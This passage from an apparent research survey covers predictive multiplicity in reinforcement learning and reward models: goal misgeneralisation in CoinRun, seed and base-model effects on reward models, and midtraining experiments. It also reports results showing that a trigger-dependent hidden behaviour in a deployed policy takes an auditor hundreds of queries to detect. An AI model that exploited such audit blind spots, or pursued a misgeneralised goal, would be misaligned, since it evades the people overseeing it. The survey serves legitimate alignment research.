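Some of the variation comes from near-ties, where small errors in the estimated values decide which of two almost equally good actions the algorithm picks. With a two-way tie in each of twenty states, there are 2²⁰ optimal policies, or about a million. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* that existing algorithms can return exponentially many different policies across runs for this reason. Their algorithm draws a tolerance at random, treats every action within that tolerance of the best as tied, and takes whichever comes first in a fixed order. The random draw makes it unlikely that an action lies so close to the cutoff that it counts as tied in some runs but not others. They prove that, with high probability, the algorithm returns a near-optimal policy from a list whose length grows only polynomially with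 the numbers of states, actions and steps, and that the list cannot always be reduced to one policy.

The proof covers environments small enough to list every state in a table. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same aim but uses neural networks, and its method makes separately trained policies control a simulated running cheetah in more similar ways. Agreement between runs makes a system more predictable from one update to the next, but it doesn't make the chosen behaviour right. A fixed order of actions is a convention, as setting r(C) to 0 would be in the example with three responses.

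### Finding out which policy a developer has deployed

If many policies earn the same reward, an outside auditor may want to know which one is in use. In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) study how many questions this takes. They describe a policy by its occupancy, which is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's average reward is the sum of each share times the reward for that state and action, so very different occupancies can earn the same amount.

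Their measure of capacity reflects how many distinct kinds of behaviour remain among the near-optimal policies that a developer might deploy. It is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of groups needed to cover these policies' occupancies, where every member of a group must lie within a small fixed distance of the group's centre. A capacity of 10 bits therefore means 1,024 groups.

In the hardest case for an auditor, which Shihab and colleagues call a hidden branch, a start state leads at random to one of M branches, each a long chain of states. Every step earns a reward of 1 whatever the policy does, so every policy is optimal. There are M policies to consider, and policy i takes an unusual action throughout branch i and the ordinary action everywhere else. The auditor knows all this and may choose any state to learn what the deployed policy does there.

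Suppose each policy is equally likely, and the auditor checks n different branches. The unusual branch is among them with probability n/M. If it isn't, M − n candidates remain and the auditor has to guess. The probability of naming the right policy is therefore

n/M + (M − n)/M × 1/(M − n) = (n + 1)/M.

No strategy does better. With 1,000 policies, 99 queries give at most a 10% chance of success, and a 90% chance takes 899 queries. In this example the unusual action doesn't reduce the reward, because every step earns 1. The action would matter if the reward omitted something people care about, such as whether it sends private data to a stranger.

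Shihab and colleagues stress that large capacity alone doesn't make auditing hard. An 8 × 8 grid has 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners, all of them optimal. An auditor can identify the policy's route in 14 queries by asking which move it makes at the start, following that move, and asking again at each new square. The first answer rules out half the routes. In the hidden-branch example, most answers rule out only one policy, so an auditor needs 921 queries for a 90% chance of identifying the right one among 1,024. A language model that behaves unusually only after one rare phrase would be hard to identify, like the hidden branch, whereas one whose tone differs from the other candidates' in every reply would be as easy to identify as a route on the grid.

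Auditing is even harder if each query returns only one randomly chosen action, as when someone samples a reply from a language model. Suppose a policy normally takes an action half the time, but takes it 52% of the time in at most one of 64 suspect states. Detecting whether such a state exists takes on the order of 160,000 samples. These bounds apply only to an auditor who can observe behaviour but can't inspect the network or its training data.

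Shihab and colleagues also prove that a developer can shrink the set of candidates by penalising distance from the occupancy of a trusted reference policy. On a 6 × 6 grid with 252 shortest routes, a strong enough penalty leaves only the reference route. The penalty in RLHF looks similar, but the theorem applies only if the reference policy is already optimal, in which case the developer could simply deploy it. In RLHF, the reference policy is the one the developer is trying to improve.

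### CoinRun and the wrong goal

The best-known simulation of this kind uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the far right. The agents received 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still skilfully avoiding the obstacles.

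The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but acts as if it were pursuing something other than the intended goal. The reward was correct, but in the training levels "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" call for the same behaviour, so the reward gave no basis for preferring an agent with one goal over an agent with the other.

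"Reach the end" might have been the wrong description, since the coin had always stood next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall passable. The agent kept moving right through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so the same network had learned two different substitutes for the coin.

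CoinRun also shows why agreement between training runs is weak evidence that a policy is right. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across random seeds. At least two goals fitted the training levels, but something about the network and the training algorithm led the agent to learn the wrong one every time. A developer who retrained the agent and compared the copies would have found little disagreement.

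In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the result with a different training algorithm and ten seeds. They also give an example closer to human feedback, in which Alice twice chooses a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. Her real preferences subtract 1 point per unit of cost, 5 per stop and 3 for flying at night. An assistant could explain both choices equally well with weights of +1, −5 and +2 for the same three features, because Alice was never offered a non-stop day flight. If she is later offered a non-stop day flight costing 4 and a non-stop night flight costing 8, her own scores are −4 and −11, but the assistant's are 4 and 10, so it books the more expensive night flight.

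### What later work did about CoinRun

The most direct remedy is to train on cases where the two goals lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

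Training levels that separate the intended goal from a wrong one can also be too rare to help. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of levels separate the two goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible score, it can end with that agent. In two of their three maze games, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated the goals. In the third, about 1% was enough.

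They instead train on the levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. If a policy pursues the wrong goal, those tend to be the levels that separate the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst shortfall is close to the minimum achievable cannot misgeneralise badly on any mix of the levels considered. In a game where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in one corner, all the versions of the method they tried worked when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a more complex game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible score was wrong. The method also needs a correct reward on the levels that separate the goals, which in the example with three responses would mean that somebody had already judged C.

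Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a method meant to work without new rewards. Their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, but a simple program that kept moving right got it in 55.50%, so most of the agent's successes were accidental. Their method let an agent look at unrewarded test levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. After a person picked the correct candidate from two images, further training raised the figure to 71.70%. Maximising the average of the two candidates instead gave 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check, but the comparison shows how much a single human answer adds once the two candidates have been identified.

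### When the random seed changes the goal

Agents trained with different random seeds don't always behave as similarly as they did in CoinRun. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that it had learned to seek colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze, where one training run took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours.

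Of 100 agents given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many went to the gem and many to the line. This is probably because computers store yellow in both the red and green channels of an image, so an agent can learn to find a yellow object through either, and training did not favour one over the other. An agent that relies on the green channel can still see a green line, while one that relies on the red channel sees mainly the yellow gem. This explanation is incomplete, though, because the agents' choices between red and green lines accounted for only about half of the variation in how often they chose the gem over a red line.

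Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line. A developer who trained ten agents would have had about a 2% chance of seeing such a case. The seed in these experiments set the training mazes as well as the starting weights, so the agents didn't learn from identical data. The taxi experiment isolates the effect of chance more cleanly.

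The goal an agent learns also depends on what it learned earlier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 maze agents to reach one coloured shape, or one and then another in a later stage of training, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they fitted a score to every object using the Bradley-Terry formula. For 89.73% of pairs held back from fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often, although training had never rewarded consistent choices within such pairs. Agents often remained attracted to features of the earlier goal after training on the later one.

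Brown and Young could predict much of this from the order and content of training, using one model with 57 fitted numbers for all the agents. So the choice between goals that fit equally well can have systematic causes. Those causes may be specific to the set-up, however, since shape generally mattered more than colour for these agents, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one seed, so they couldn't measure how much chance affects the results.

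### From mazes to language models

Simulations show that policies that perform equally well in training can behave very differently, even when the reward is correct and the researchers can check every reachable state. The argument also applies outside mazes, because writing text is a sequence of actions too, one per token, as Gross and colleagues point out. Shah and colleagues found a related failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it with ten worked examples in which it had to ask for two unknown values before doing a sum. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was.

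The frequencies don't carry over to language models. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say that training hundreds of copies of a frontier model would be infeasible, so nobody knows how often one would turn out like their rare agents. Proving that two models behave identically is also out of reach. A program could prove this for 82 policies in the taxi simulation because it has just 72,064 states. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so testers can find differences between two models but can't prove that there are none.

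The small networks also started from random weights, whereas copies of a language model usually start from the same base model. A shared base might lead every copy to the intended goal, because it already represents the difference between a coin and the end of a level, or it might lead every copy to the same wrong goal, as happened in CoinRun. Maze experiments can't show which is more likely, but researchers can test this by fine-tuning language models on examples that fit two different motives.

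## Experiments that train several reward models on the same preferences

Unlike the maze agents, a reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model. Its scores for responses that nobody judged may therefore depend on chance during fine-tuning or pretraining, or on which base model the developer picked. Researchers can separate these influences by keeping the preferences fixed and changing one thing at a time. The resulting differences count as predictive multiplicity only if the reward models also predict human choices about equally well, and not every experiment checked this.

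### Five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds

In the most complete experiment of this kind, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) pretrained T5, an older family of Google language models, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. In one task people had chosen between summaries of Reddit posts, and in another between replies from a digital assistant.

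The 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they matched the human choice on held-out pairs of summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For assistant replies, the figures were 69.2% and 0.6 points. Two summary models with this accuracy could still disagree on up to 57% of pairs if they were never wrong about the same pair.

The researchers measured disagreement on new text using best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table shows the share of prompts on which two reward models picked the same response out of 16. Two models picking at random would agree on 6% of prompts.

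| Task | Parameters | Same pretraining run, different fine-tuning seed | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant replies | 220 million | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant replies | 770 million | 58% | 41% |
| Assistant replies | 3 billion | 55% | 44% |

Reward models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time on both tasks and at every size. Models from the same run agreed more often, but the gap in agreement was smaller for larger models. For summaries it fell from 25 points at the smallest size to 17 at the largest, so the fine-tuning seed mattered more in the larger models. Three sizes are too few to tell whether the trend continues in models a hundred times larger.

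Many of these disagreements were between responses of similar quality. In the largest summary models, with 16 candidates, a reward model gave its own picks an average score of 2.45 and the picks of a model from another pretraining run 2.02. These scores are comparable because the training had removed the arbitrary constants. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.43 means that people would prefer the model's own pick about 60% of the time. Unselected summaries averaged 0.67, so the other model's picks still achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement.

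A developer who checked one reward model against another from the same pretraining run would have underestimated even this gap. The second model scored the picks at 2.26, only 0.19 below the picking model's own score. Reward models from the same pretraining run have some errors in common, so they tend to overrate the same responses.

Selecting from 16 candidates is mild optimisation, and reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. To track agreement during reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the current policy every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, and it fell most when the penalty for moving away from the reference policy was weak and when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. Similarly, in the example with three responses, the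 disagreement between r and r′ hardly matters until optimisation makes C common.

All the reward models shared some errors. Policies trained against each of five summary models wrote much longer summaries than people had seen when giving their preferences. On the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data were lists, but policies trained against three of the five reward models wrote lists about half the time. As in CoinRun, models from different training runs could agree without having learned what people wanted.

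The pretraining seed determined both the starting weights and the sample of web text used for training, because no run completed a full pass through the collection. Some of the apparent effect of random starting weights may therefore come from slight differences in the training text, although all the samples came from the same source.

### Seed tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have published a full repetition on current models. An obvious reason is the cost of pretraining a model several times. Repeating only the fine-tuning is much cheaper, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which proposes a way to choose the response pairs most worth judging, includes a test of this kind with five random seeds. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of how well reward models recognise better responses, varied by only about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the spread in accuracy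 that Eisenstein and colleagues found. On one part of the benchmark, however, the variation was 0.072. According to *ActiveUltraFeedback*, this indicates that how well a reward model resolves subtle differences in preference depends heavily on its random starting conditions. Neither figure measures how often two of the models disagreed about the same pair, which could have been often even if their scores were identical.

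A developer can also search for disagreement deliberately. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains policies to write pairs of responses on which an ensemble of preference models disagrees. On 5,000 pairs for new prompts, training raised the average variance of the ensemble's outputs from 0.0051 to 0.0139. After training, 11.2% of pairs exceeded a level of disagreement that only 1% had exceeded before. Ordinary responses therefore understate how much the models can disagree, just as ordinary retraining understated the multiplicity in the classifiers of Marx and colleagues. Training against a single reward model doesn't aim at disagreement, but it may still lead there, because the other models are likely to differ on a response that one model overrates.

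Some of the measured difference between models trained with different seeds can come from randomness in sampling their answers. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and labels problems as difficult according to a model's sampled answers. With 32 answers per problem, the sets of problems labeled difficult overlapped by 75% between models trained with different seeds. When the same trained model was sampled twice, the two sets overlapped by only 80%. Sampling alone reproduced about 81% of the apparent difference between seeds, and still about 74% with 128 answers per problem.

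Sampling noise affects comparisons of policies more than comparisons of reward models, because a policy can give a different answer each time, while a reward model normally gives a fixed score to a fixed response. In the best-of-16 results, the reward models scored the same candidates, so sampling noise can't explain why two of them picked different ones. It could explain part of the difference between two policies, unless the researchers accounted for how much each policy's answers to the same prompt vary.

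### Ten reward models on one shared network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) report in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* that ten identically configured reward models gave widely varying scores to the same response. They first trained one reward model from Gemma-2B-it, a small Google language model, on about 50,000 comparisons. Then they froze the network, attached nine more output layers beside the original one, and trained only these ten layers. Each layer turned the network's 2,048 internal numbers into a score.

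They tested the ten models on four parts of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. For each response that people had preferred, they calculated the variance of the ten scores. It averaged more than 4 on every part, which is a standard deviation of about 2. Within a single reward model, a score difference of 2 means a predicted 88% chance that people choose the higher-scoring response. Banerjee and colleagues also found that the gap between the preferred and the rejected response varied substantially across the ten models, so the models differed by more than an arbitrary constant.

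The experiment is still weaker evidence than "ten independently trained reward models" suggests. With the network frozen, each score is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 numbers, and the Bradley-Terry loss is a convex function of the weights, so different runs can't get stuck in different local minima. If all ten layers had been trained to convergence on the same comparisons, they would normally have produced nearly the same scores.

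They stopped well before that. Training lasted about 2,060 steps with a learning rate of at most 0.00001. The optimiser, a version of Adam, typically moves a weight by no more than roughly the learning rate per step, so few weights can have moved by more than about 0.02. Random starting weights in a layer of this size are often about that large. Much of the disagreement may therefore be left over from the starting weights, like the score for C in a reward model that is just a table. Full retraining could reduce the disagreement because it would run for longer, or increase it because the networks themselves would differ.

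It is also unclear whether the ten models were equally accurate, because *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives RewardBench results only for the ten combined. They averaged 69.4, with 95.6 on ordinary chat but 55.9 on safety.

The variation carried over into policies. Banerjee and Gopalan trained 40 copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews, using standard reinforcement learning and rewards from the ten models. A larger reward model then scored the results. The average score rose from 0.19 for the original GPT-2 to 0.34, but the standard deviation across the copies was about 0.24, more than the average gain. That standard deviation combines disagreement between the reward models with chance in the reinforcement learning. Because the results varied this much, they propose training that takes the variance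 into account.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

Changing the base model has a more consistent effect. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading public reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used exhaustive token search, which means posing a question with a one-word answer and having the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a response. This finds the highest-scoring token with certainty, without anyone having to decide in advance which answers to test.

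Christian, Kirk and colleagues had introduced the method in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama favored variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across the ten models, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variation in how much pairs of models differed in their token rankings.

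The later study tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. Psychologists distinguish agency, which concerns individual goals (success, ability, freedom), from communion, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship), and have compiled lists of words for each. Christian and colleagues had the ten reward models score these words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the models were probably not just favouring familiar words whatever the question.

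The differences were of medium size, between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. If two groups follow normal distributions that far apart, a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time. The contrast was sharper among the ten highest-scoring tokens, where Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. These tokens matter most when a developer optimises a policy, because the exponential in the formula for the best policy strongly favours the highest scores.

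Results for a second set of word lists, covering five moral concerns, were less clear. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher on both questions. If these differences came from preferring a value, they should reverse between the two questions, so they may reflect something else about the words.

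Christian and colleagues describe their findings as a form of model multiplicity and refer to similar performance on RewardBench, but the ten reward models ranked from 3rd to 40th on its leaderboard. Size also varied with the base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, whereas no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion. The comparison therefore shows that good reward models in use differ in this way, but not that equally accurate ones do.

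### Tracing the difference to pretraining

The base models differ in the same way before anyone turns them into reward models. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that the smallest Gemma 2 model and a small Llama 3.2 model gave to 82 of the words. They found the same pattern of agency and communion in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions.

They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward, using the DPO formula β log(policy / reference). If Gemma is the reference and Llama the policy, the formula gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The log ratio alone exaggerates differences in tokens that both models almost never produce. A token with probability one in a million under Llama and one in a billion under Gemma gets a log ratio of 6.9, while one with probabilities of 60% and 10% gets only 1.8. The researchers therefore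 multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities.

To validate the measure, they fine-tuned a Gemma model to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "tradition", and confirmed that the measure recovered the change. They then compared all 21 pairs of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models in their sample, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size. This result is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run, because it recurred across so many separately trained models.

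A developer who builds both the policy and the reward model on one of these base models inherits its preference twice. If Llama makes "Freedom" likely in the reference policy and also raises its reward, the two effects multiply in the formula for the best policy. Keeping the policy close to the reference doesn't help, since the reference has the same preference.

### How much preference data removes the difference

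Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, and used identical settings and data for both. They used one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, and subsets of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a much larger one.

On the dataset of 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed at first, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained. Longer training on the same comparisons made no difference.

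With about 100,000 comparisons or more, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models largely disappeared. This suggests that the feedback contained some evidence about these words, even though few people can have compared one-word answers to such questions, and that the smaller sets of comparisons had too little of it. In the example, this is like enough comparisons between A and B eventually changing the score for C through the weights they share.

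But the gap didn't always close. Christian and colleagues trained further reward models from Qwen2.5, a Chinese model with 3 billion parameters, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma. Its gap from the other two didn't narrow over 106,000 comparisons, and if anything it grew. They also found a large gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences, so this result doesn't show what 630,000 comparisons would do in ordinary training.

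These experiments rule out differences in data and training settings as the reason the reward models disagree, but they leave two gaps. Christian and colleagues don't report how accurately their own reward models predicted human choices, so some of the differences could come from a less accurate model. They also fixed the random seeds, so readers can't compare the effect of changing the base model with the effect of retraining on the same base. The use of one-word answers is a smaller concern, because the 2025 study had already searched for high-scoring answers of two and nine tokens and found similar patterns.

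Research on policies offers some support as well. In *Inside You Are Many Wolves* (2026), Murthy and colleagues tracked how language models trade one value against another during RLHF. According to Christian and colleagues, they also found that differences between base models were largest at the start of training and narrowed without disappearing.

### Where the training data cover the question

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the base model mattered less than the training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, they took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They trained Llama, Qwen and OLMo models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on datasets in which the share of answers from one group ranged from 0% to 100%. The feedback came from survey majorities rather than from people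 comparing responses.

Each model first learned to imitate answers through supervised fine-tuning. Some were then trained with DPO, some with GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that rewards sampled answers relative to one another), and some with both. The researchers measured the share of each model's answers that matched the first group, excluding answers that matched neither. On reworded versions of training questions, this share depended heavily on the mixture of answers in the training data, and models usually gave the majority side's answers more often than they appeared in that mixture. The size of this increase depended more on the sequence of training methods than on the base model.

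Random variation between training runs had a limited effect. Liu and colleagues repeated the training on party questions with three seeds, which changed the order of the data, the starting values of the added weights and the answers sampled during GRPO. The typical standard deviation of the share was between 1.2 and 7.6 percentage points, depending on the model and training methods. It was lowest when DPO followed supervised fine-tuning, at no more than 2.3 points. When GRPO replaced DPO, it was 6.4 points for two of the three models, perhaps because GRPO trains the model on its own sampled answers, so one chance difference can lead to others.

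With supervised fine-tuning alone, starting from the developers' instruction-tuned versions of the models instead of the purely pretrained ones changed the average share by only 2 points, about as much as expected from different seeds. The difference was larger for DPO and GRPO.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, then trained all of them further on new mixtures. More supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mixture brought every version close to 50%, but DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they had started.

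The DPO formula explains this. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and the other 10%, and half of the comparisons favour each answer. The reward difference that best fits these comparisons is zero. In DPO, the reward difference is β times the logarithm of the factor by which the ratio between the answers' probabilities has changed from the reference, so the ratio stays at 90 to 10. Supervised fine-tuning matches the proportions in the data, which gives 50 to 50. Under DPO, eleven policies can therefore fit the same balanced comparisons equally well, each measured against its own reference, and keep their different political leanings.

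Some of these leanings may not be political. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too. The models had apparently learned to prefer certain option numbers, which happened to match one group's answers. A political leaning and a preference for option numbers both fit the training data, and only changing the format distinguished them.

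The Llama and Gemma reward models were tested on one-word questions unlike most of the training comparisons. The survey results came mainly from topics that the training data covered directly, and training had a weaker effect on survey questions that the data did not cover. Together, the studies suggest that what a model inherits from its base model matters most on questions that the feedback covers least, which is also where the reward models in a Rashomon set can differ.

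### Whether chance or inheritance is larger

No experiment has varied both the seed and the base model for reward models and measured the effects on one scale. The closest comparison, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), examines 32 cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgment) in instruction-tuned language models. The researchers fine-tuned the same pretrained models on the same instructions with different seeds, then separated the influence of the pretrained model from that of the instruction data. The biases came mainly from the pretrained model, and the seed added only a little variation.

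This is compatible with the finding that changing only the fine-tuning seed changed 43% of best-of-16 choices in the largest summary models. That finding concerns choices between particular responses, while the effect of the base model was measured across many words. Suppose a new seed changes each word's score by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and a different base model raises the score of every communion word by 0.4. For a single word, the seed matters more. In the average over 100 communion words, the random changes mostly cancel and leave a standard deviation of 0.1, while the shift of 0.4 remains. Chance can therefore dominate the choice between two particular responses even when the base model has the larger effect on a model's general tendencies.

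Systematic inheritance probably affects general tendencies more than chance does, though the direct evidence comes from instruction-tuned models. Chance in fine-tuning does have a large effect on individual choices, at least in the older models where researchers have measured it.

A developer who retrains a reward model with several seeds sees only the variation due to chance. Suppose every retraining on one base model gives C a score between 2.5 and 3.5, and every retraining on another gives it between −1.5 and −0.5. In the example, with β = 0.5, the optimised policy would produce C between 42% and 84% of the time with the first base model, and less than 0.2% of the time with the second. A developer who did ten runs on the first would find C common every time, and might conclude that the comparisons had determined C's score, although nobody had judged C.

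The seed's effect on a reward model is random, because the developer could just as easily have drawn another number, but the choice of Llama or Gemma as the base model has a stable effect. Nothing in the feedback supports the resulting preference, yet a developer can predict its direction from the base model's probabilities before collecting any comparisons. Developers choose a base model for its performance, price or licence, and everyone who chooses the same one starts with the same preference.

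The pretraining seed is a random number, but the company that releases a base model draws it only once, and every reward model built on that release inherits the result. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that changing this seed can change which response a reward model picks. Nobody outside the companies that made Llama and Gemma can pretrain either model again with a different seed, so it is unknown how much of the difference between them comes from the seed and how much from their training data and methods.

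## Experiments that train language models on examples fitting two different motives

Developers can train a base model on more documents before fine-tuning it, to change what the fine-tuned model inherits. This stage is called midtraining. Several groups have tested whether it can determine which policy a language model learns when several fit the fine-tuning data equally well.

In many of these experiments, researchers pick two motives and fine-tune a model on examples for which both motives give the same answer. They then test the model on cases where the motives give different answers. A motive here means only a rule that predicts what the model does, such as "choose the cheapest option". CoinRun had the same structure, because the coin was always at the end of the level during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity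 and proves that it can lead to goal misgeneralisation. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens and what influences it.

Most of the feedback in these experiments consists of demonstrations for the model to imitate rather than human comparisons between responses. Programs or other language models usually wrote the demonstrations. Models trained on human comparisons might generalise differently.

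### Two reasons for the same taste in cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two model specs, which are documents setting out how a model should behave and why. One spec attributed a preference for cream cheese over Brie to valuing affordable things, and the other attributed it to valuing American things. They trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B, each on synthetic documents discussing a different spec. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on chats that expressed the cheese preferences without giving a reason.

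The copy with the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The copy with the America documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results are averages over four training seeds. Copies that received the documents but not the cheese chats showed the values less strongly.

A model could value both affordability and American culture, however, and Li and colleagues measured the two with different questions. Their experiment shows that the documents influenced what the models learned beyond cheese, but it doesn't show which value a model would follow if the two conflicted.

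Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models with one seed each, reconstructing the parts of the data that Li and colleagues hadn't released. They also tested a simpler explanation. Documents that praise America might make a model pro-American by themselves, whether or not it ever sees a chat about cheese. Baines and colleagues therefore calculated

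(effect of the documents when cheese chats follow) − (effect of the documents when no cheese chats follow).

This difference should be about zero if the documents merely passed on the opinions they contain, so only a positive value is evidence that they changed what the model inferred from ambiguous feedback. It was clearly positive in six of the twelve comparisons, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in the other five. For Llama it was 0.16 for American values and −0.04 for affordability, and the second figure could easily be chance. Baines and colleagues conclude that the effect is small and inconsistent in models of this size. A developer who only wants a particular policy may not mind whether the model learned it from the documents' opinions or inferred it from the feedback.

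### Choosing a ship's crew by rule or by price

Baines and colleagues' own experiment puts two motives in conflict. In an invented world of sea trade, an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages. One motive is to follow a charter, under which a crew qualifies only if its skill at least equals the voyage's difficulty, it has made fewer than three voyages that week, and it has any specialty the voyage requires. The job goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. The charter has no rule about price. The other motive is to maximise profit, which means hiring the crew with the lowest total price.

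One training example has a voyage of difficulty 4 and five crews, all with the required specialty and fewer than three voyages that week:

| Crew | Skill | Total price |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

Kest is both the only crew that qualifies and the cheapest, so either motive would lead a model to choose it. If Kest charged 200 more, the charter would still require Kest, but Uvara would be more profitable. The test cases contain such conflicts, and in them the crew the charter requires costs on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew.

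The main model was GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. One version trained on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, another on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control version on unrelated text. All three then trained on the same general instruction-following data and the same 8,192 crew assignments. In two further conditions, Baines and colleagues replaced 164 (2%) of the assignments with examples in which the motives conflict and the clerk follows one of them. The table gives the share of test cases in which each model followed the charter and the share in which it made the profitable choice.

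| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 164 favour profit | 164 favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% charter, 7% profit | 13% charter, 82% profit | 92% charter, 5% profit |
| Unrelated | 37% charter, 55% profit | 5% charter, 92% profit | 77% charter, 9% profit |
| Profit | 5% charter, 92% profit | 0% charter, 62% profit | 38% charter, 46% profit |

(In the remaining cases the model chose another crew or gave an answer that a program couldn't read. Unreadable answers were usually rare, but made up 38% for the profit version trained with 164 further profit examples.)

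Two models given identical fine-tuning on only ambiguous examples behaved in almost opposite ways. This is stronger evidence than the cheese experiment because both models faced the same choice, and no option satisfied both motives.

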